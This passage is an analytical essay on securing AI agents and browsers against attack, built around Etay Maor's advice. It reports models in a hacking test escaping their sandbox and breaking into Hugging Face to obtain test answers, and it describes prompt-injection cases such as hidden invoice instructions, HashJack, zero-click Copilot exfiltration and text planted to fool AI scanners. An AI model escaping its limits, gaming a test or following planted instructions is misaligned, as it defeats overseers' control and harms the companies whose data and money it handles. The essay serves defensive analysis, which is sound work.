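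Maor's content rules only partly address this, because DLP software may not notice when a nurse describes a patient whose rare disease could identify them without a name. A hospital that can't accept such mistakes should block external chatbots for staff who handle patient records and give them an internal tool. Maor's framework allows blocking by application and by user, so this would follow his advice as long as the hospital provided the internal tool.

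Content rules are also a poor defence against a provider the company doesn't trust, because even a question without confidential data can reveal what the company is working on. Netskope found that 43% of organisations blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, partly over concerns about transparency and who controls the data. Employees lose little from a block when an approved chatbot does the same job.

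Netskope reports that 90% of organisations block some AI applications. It calls these policies "very effective" because the average organisation went from using six AI applications to eight in a year, while the number Netskope tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600. This is weak evidence, since most employees would never have tried most of those applications anyway.

A quick block can still be reasonable while a company works out something better. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. A company in that position may not have content controls ready, and waiting for them would mean accepting more leaks. One participant in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* planned the reverse: "we'll probably block it after we've given them a corporate-sanctioned version". Providing an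 approved tool first is closer to Maor's advice and gives employees less reason to look for a workaround, but it leaves the data exposed in the meantime.

A permanent, company-wide ban is much harder to justify because employees can get around it on their personal devices, as DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* points out. Kaspersky's measures for enforcing a complete ban therefore include prohibiting personal devices for work and using video analytics to catch employees photographing their screens. Few offices would tolerate that, and it is considerably more intrusive than checking what people type into a chatbot.

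## AI agents, AI browsers and defenders' own use of AI

Maor's main worry about AI agents is excessive agency, which means giving them more permissions than they need. He said on Today in Tech that the "real danger" is "excessive permissions" rather than bad prompts, and noted that people already give agents access to calendars, credit cards and HR systems.

Suppose a company's AI agent reads the accounts inbox, checks each invoice against the supplier's record and schedules the payment. An attacker sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's own. A chatbot could only misreport the invoice, but the agent can change the record and send the money.

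Maor and colleagues describe how Cato's researchers demonstrated a similar attack on Atlassian's workplace software, in which outside material such as a support ticket could make an AI workflow leak internal data. Criminals have begun to try this too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes prompt injection of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, among the methods of opportunistic hackers, though it gives no success rate.

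### Double agents

Maor also worries about agents that deal with other companies' systems. In his "double agent" scenario, the invoice agent queries a supplier's agent about a late delivery. An attacker who has already compromised the supplier puts malicious instructions in the reply, and the company's agent follows them using its own permissions. Maor says the company wouldn't know where the problem started, because current agents leave no record of which systems handled a message.

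He wants agents to sign every exchange cryptographically. Each agent would sign its messages with a secret key, and the recipient could use the matching public key to check who sent a message and whether anyone had altered it. After an attack, the company could trace the bad instruction to the supplier and stop accepting its messages. Signatures would also make it much harder for an outsider to impersonate the supplier.

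But signatures wouldn't stop the double agent, because the supplier's compromised agent would sign the malicious reply with its genuine key. The company would still have to limit what its own agent can do after reading a signed message.

Maor said in November 2025 that there was "nothing close to a standard yet" for this. That was a little too strong. Two months earlier, Google had announced its Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed "mandates" to record what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Agent2Agent, an open protocol for communication between agents, already let an agent sign the "card" that describes it. Neither amounts to signing every exchange, so Maor was right that much of the work remained.

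### Limiting what an agent can do

The 2026 Cato CTRL report recommends that companies treat everything an AI tool reads as untrusted, including web addresses and file fragments. They should inspect it before the tool processes it and keep it separate from the tool's own instructions. This is worth doing, but an invoice agent has to read invoices, and a sentence like "our bank details have changed" may be an attack or a genuine notice from a supplier.

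Least privilege is more dependable. Maor and colleagues would separate the rights to read, write and execute, and avoid broad permissions that never expire. The invoice agent needs to read supplier records but not edit them. Without edit rights, it should be unable to change the bank details even if it follows the hidden instruction.

They also want a person or an automated policy check to approve high-risk actions, such as data exports and system changes. Human approval works only if the person has enough information to know when to refuse. The agent's summary may repeat the attacker's false information, so the approval screen should show the old and new account numbers directly from the payment system. Someone who approves 200 routine requests a day will probably stop reading them, which is a good reason to ask for approval rarely.

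Finally, the report recommends monitoring prompts, responses and the actions that follow, with alerts for unexpected data access. This recommendation is the closest to what Cato sells, while a company can often restrict permissions and require approvals with software it already has.

Maor returned to the subject in September 2026 with a column on zero trust, the approach of checking each access request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. According to the summary on SC Media's *Etay Maor* contributor page, zero trust can help with "the blast radius problem with AI agents". The blast radius is the damage one compromised agent can do, so the aim is to contain attacks that succeed.

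### Can zero trust catch a permitted action?

One objection is that zero trust checks access, and a manipulated agent may be authorised to do what the attacker wants. Suppose the company lets its invoice agent pay registered suppliers up to $5,000. A dishonest supplier invoices for goods it never delivered and hides text in the invoice to tell the agent that a manager has approved it. The agent's identity is genuine and the payment is within its limit, so the access check passes.

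The usual reply is to check the agent's action as well, using something outside the agent. Akto, which sells security for AI agents, argues that an agent can't police itself because prompt injection attacks the same reasoning the agent would use to judge whether an action is safe. Bouzoukas (2025) proposes short-lived permissions, "tripwires" that can halt an agent's actions as it runs, and logs that nobody can rewrite. For the invoice agent, a tripwire could be a simple program that blocks any payment without a matching purchase order and delivery record. Because the program doesn't interpret the invoice's text, instructions in that text can't change its decision.

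This reply is convincing for payments because a company can specify in advance which payments are legitimate. It is less convincing for an agent that answers customer complaints, since a simple program can't tell whether a customer deserved a refund or talked the agent into one. The company can cap the refunds, but within the cap it has to either accept some bad decisions or have a person decide.

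Anthropic has published its own framework, *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026). According to Netskope's *Agents Deserve A Place In Every Zero Trust Strategy*, it suggests asking whether a control makes an attack impossible or just tedious, because tedium doesn't stop AI attackers. Removing the invoice agent's right to edit bank details does well on this test, but a filter for suspicious phrases does badly because an attacker can have an AI system reword the instruction until it gets through.

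### AI browsers and HashJack

An AI browser can summarise a page, fill in a form or make a purchase for the user. In *5 ways to effectively manage AI browsers* (SC Media, March 2026), Maor tells companies to treat these browsers as a new category of enterprise software. He warns that attackers can hide instructions in a web page or plant false information in the assistant's memory, where it may influence later sessions.

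He also describes HashJack, a technique discovered at Cato that hides instructions in a link to a legitimate website. If an AI browser passes the full link to its model, the model may follow the hidden instructions. Because the site is genuine, the usual advice to check where a link leads doesn't help.

Maor and colleagues wrongly call HashJack "the first known indirect prompt injection technique". In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in material the system reads. The fake résumé from Maor's class is another example. The new part of HashJack seems to be where it hides the instructions. In his SC Media column, published the same month, Maor describes the technique without calling it the first.

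Maor recommends five steps for managing AI browsers:

- set policies for which browsers staff may use and which tasks the assistants may perform
- adopt controls that match the threats
- limit the assistants' permissions
- monitor for unusual activity, such as unexpected data transfers
- have people check the AI's recommendations before using them

The advice on permissions matters most, but it is hard to follow because an AI browser may be able to act on any site where the employee is logged in. A company could give the assistant a separate browser profile with no access to payroll or banking. Monitoring will miss some attacks. Maor concedes that a prompt injection in a web page looks like ordinary content to a network security tool, though the tool might still detect the result, such as a large upload to an unfamiliar server.

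### When an approved tool leaks

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, describes three flaws that Cato found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents. Faisal (2026) explains in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that an attacker only had to send an employee an email containing hidden instructions, which the employee didn't need to open. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send confidential data to the attacker.

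The company has approved Copilot, and the employee has asked it a reasonable question from a work account, so this is not shadow AI. Maor's conditions on what employees may do would not have stopped the leak. Network monitoring would probably have missed it too, because in Faisal's account the data left through Microsoft's own services rather than directly from the employee's laptop.

Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed one, which it had rated critical, on 17 September and the other two on 11 and 15 November. It made the changes on its own servers and said in its advisory that customers did not need to do anything. At least one flaw remained unfixed for nearly three months after Cato's last report. Cato says it knows of no affected customers, but employees would have had little reason to notice an attack that required no click.

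The same research team had disclosed a similar Copilot flaw, EchoLeak, in June 2025, when it worked for Aim Security, which Cato bought that September. The team now complains that "too little progress has been made". The Next Web reports that Varonis, another security company, found a Copilot flaw called SearchLeak that could expose data after a single click.

None of this is a good reason to go back to personal chatbot accounts. Microsoft could fix Copilot for every customer at once, and a company can't count on the same from an obscure note-taking app. But a company that approves a tool still has to decide how much the tool should be able to read. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, and that security experts think this is often too much. Copilot may search a folder of salary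 records that somebody shared too widely years ago, even if the employee using it would never have opened that folder. Correcting old file permissions would reduce what a flaw like Cato's could expose, and a company can do that without waiting for Microsoft.

### What defenders gain from AI

Maor expects AI to strengthen both defenders and attackers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, provides a good example of the benefit to defenders. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) describes an intrusion into its internal systems by AI agents. The company uses language models to separate real warnings from routine noise, and this system flagged the attack. Staff then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The company estimates, without a controlled comparison, that this took hours instead of days.

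The analysis nearly stalled because commercial AI providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident. This would be a useful addition to Maor's advice on approving tools, since a security team could otherwise discover in an emergency that its approved chatbot blocks its requests.

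Maor warns that attackers also plant text to mislead AI scanners. In one case, he says, attackers submitted malicious code to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, with a message telling AI scanners that the code generated puppies and should be allowed. The AI allowed it. A company can limit this danger by letting an AI scanner raise alarms but never cancel a conventional scanner's alarm, though planted text might still fool the AI.

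Attackers can also use AI to get around conventional scanners. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Such a group therefore needs much less effort than before to recover from each new detection.

Cato sells automated defences, including Agentic Threat Prevention, introduced in August 2026, and AgentSense, which followed that November. Cato's statements about them are a vendor's claims. A buyer should find out, preferably from someone who doesn't sell the products, how many attacks each one misses and how often it interrupts legitimate work.

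### Has a fully autonomous attack happened?

"I haven't seen a fully autonomous AI cyberattack yet," Maor said in November 2025, adding that it was only a matter of time. He thought AI was mostly making existing attacks cheaper and faster. That month Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a group that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attacks came close to being fully autonomous, with AI doing 80–90% of the work, but people still chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. Claude also sometimes invented login details.

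The Hugging Face intrusion came eight months later. OpenAI (2026) said its own models had carried it out during a test of their hacking abilities, for which it had made them less likely to refuse such work. The test environment let the models install software packages but gave them no direct internet access. They found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the packages and used it to get online. They then worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

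*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* objects that this wasn't completely uncontrollable autonomy, because people had trained the models to find security weaknesses, given them a hacking test and removed some safeguards. That fairly describes how the attack began. But in OpenAI's account, the models chose the victim and planned the intrusion themselves, whereas people had done both in the 2025 espionage campaign. The attack itself was autonomous in any ordinary sense of the word, so Maor's forecast came true quickly. The way criminals and spies work has changed less. In the misuse cases Anthropic published in September 2026, AI agents often carried out the intrusions, but people still set the targets.

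Kramer, Cato's chief executive, argues in *The godfather of Israeli cybersecurity* (2026) that an agent can take thousands of actions before a security team notices a problem. He concludes that companies need real-time controls from security specialists and shouldn't expect AI developers to protect them. His point about speed is sound, since the attack on Hugging Face involved many thousands of actions over a weekend. The attack gives less support for relying on outside vendors, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI tools and OpenAI's security team also noticed the unusual activity.

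The incident also shows that least privilege can fail. OpenAI had restricted the models' network access to one connection, much as Maor recommends for agents, and they escaped through it. Restricting an ordinary invoice agent's permissions should still prevent a lot of harm, because such an agent is very unlikely to look for unknown software flaws. But Maor's prediction that companies which prepare now "will be fine" is too confident, because a capable enough model may be able to break the software that enforces the restrictions.
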